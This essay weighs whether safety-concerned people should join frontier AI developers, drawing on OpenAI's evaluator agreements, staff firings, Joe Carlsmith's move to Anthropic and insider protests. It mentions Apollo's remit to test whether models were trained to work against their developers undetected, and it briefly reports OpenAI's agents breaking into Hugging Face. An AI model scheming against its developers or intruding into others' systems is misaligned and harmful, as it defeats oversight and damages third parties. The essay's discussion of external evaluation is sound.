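OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other groups on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. Its work is partly to find out whether training has rewarded models for working against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what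 it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell its readers so.

These are better terms than most reviewers get, but Sam Altman had promised outsiders the same access as employees. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two of the four groups seem free to talk to staff. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. That would discourage employees who have something awkward to report. OpenAI says it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

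Reviewers also depend on staff who aren't afraid to help them. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns, but gave no details. Even if OpenAI is right, its remaining staff may now hesitate to answer a reviewer's questions. A company could reduce this fear by agreeing in writing, before a review starts, what staff may share.

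### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

A person considering joining a frontier developer can ask the same questions. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote the essays on control of the future, faced this choice in 2025. That autumn he left Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic write the document that describes how its model Claude should behave, and he explained his reasons in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

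He thought the work suited him unusually well. He had written about AI companies from a distance for years, and he thought he would learn how a leading developer operates. He admitted that the document might not matter much, because the greatest danger comes from AI systems that disobey their instructions. But instructions can also lead to disaster when a system follows them too literally, and they affect other risks, such as people misusing AI to seize power.

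Carlsmith, a new Anthropic employee, puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity's future in double digits and says that Anthropic could play an important part in causing this. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He also believes that no developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and the only acceptable reason he sees for trying is that somebody else might build it anyway. He still thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because it can study dangerous models, share evidence of danger and support regulation. But he is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing these things even when they would badly hurt its business.

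Carlsmith also tried to limit the job's effect on him. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he speaks only for himself. If he can't do as much public writing as he wants, he will count that as a strong reason to leave. He wanted to manage his finances so that he could comfortably resign or see his shares lose value. In the discussion of his essay, a reader argued that someone in his position shouldn't own shares. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, but he gave weight to what he could do with the money for charity, his family and his own freedom. He planned to accept the shares for now and keep thinking about it.

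His move does badly on Habryka's test, since he went to a place that rewards people for building more powerful AI. It does better on some of the other tests, because he can leave, his managers can overrule him, and he had published his views before Anthropic hired him. He would find it harder to say what the influence is for and by when he will use it. He says a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and one reader asked him what conditions would make that right. Without an answer, he could stay for many years, always believing that the time had not quite come.

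### The case against joining

The essay *Several promising software engineers have asked me* answers "No" to anyone who asks whether to work at a frontier developer. It argues that these companies mainly produce research that makes AI more powerful, and that their safety work mostly helps them to continue. For example, training models on human feedback began as alignment research and made chatbots good enough to sell. A safety researcher's results may go into the next product even if she refuses to work on capabilities.

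The essay also argues that a newcomer probably couldn't change the company's course, because the most reckless competitor sets the pace and people who object lose standing with colleagues. Staying in order to raise the alarm is also a weak plan, because senior staff see the important information first, a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and there may be no single moment when the danger becomes obvious to outsiders. The argument that a less careful person would otherwise take the job works only if the careful person has nothing better to do elsewhere. The essay recommends working in policy or at independent groups such as METR, Apollo and Redwood.

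This is a strong argument against an ordinary engineering job, and Carlsmith accepts many of its premises. One of his readers called his essay a full justification for not working at Anthropic. But "always" is too strong. METR and Apollo can examine unreleased models only because somebody inside the company wants them to and knows what to show them. If everyone who cared about safety stayed away, these groups would have nobody to talk to. The disagreement is therefore about how much such insiders achieve.

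### How much have insiders changed?

The largest display of staff power, the revolt that brought Altman back to OpenAI in 2023, did not favour oversight. Staff protests also helped stop Greg Brockman's second gift to Leading the Future. Staff evidently have great power when many of them want the same thing and the company can't replace them quickly.

Smaller groups of worried employees have achieved less. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, some OpenAI staff told managers before the end of 2022 that the company protected its secrets badly, and others later took such concerns to the board. Some came to think that the leadership cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. An executive did not move a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work until August 2026, about a month after OpenAI's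 agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in may have influenced that decision more than years of warnings did.

Resigning has a mixed record too. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the safety of very advanced AI had left. OpenAI kept building more capable models without them. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone, two current employees publicly confirmed some of what he said, according to Fortune (2026). One was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes him as saying that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The public learned something important from someone in a position to know, which counts in favour of having such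 people inside AI companies.

Staff have also appealed to governments. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies wrote to the US government asking for ways to slow AI down if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). By the end of November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were also asking for limits, but *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026) notes that there were still no new laws. The letter may have influenced the executives, though the Hugging Face attack had also caused widespread alarm by then.

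*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the most hopeful account. Amodei says he asks people who choose Anthropic for some responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always then take more interest in the practice. If he is right, a recruit can influence several companies before starting work. But he has a strong incentive to believe this, and he gives no figures. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think it will help them fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about what recruits want.

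Given this evidence, a newcomer has little reason to expect to change a company's course alone. Her best chance is to have a specific job that makes outside checks possible, or to act with many colleagues at once, and in both cases she needs to be able to afford to leave. Before she starts, she could write down what would make her resign and give a copy to a friend who doesn't work in AI and can ask her about it every year.
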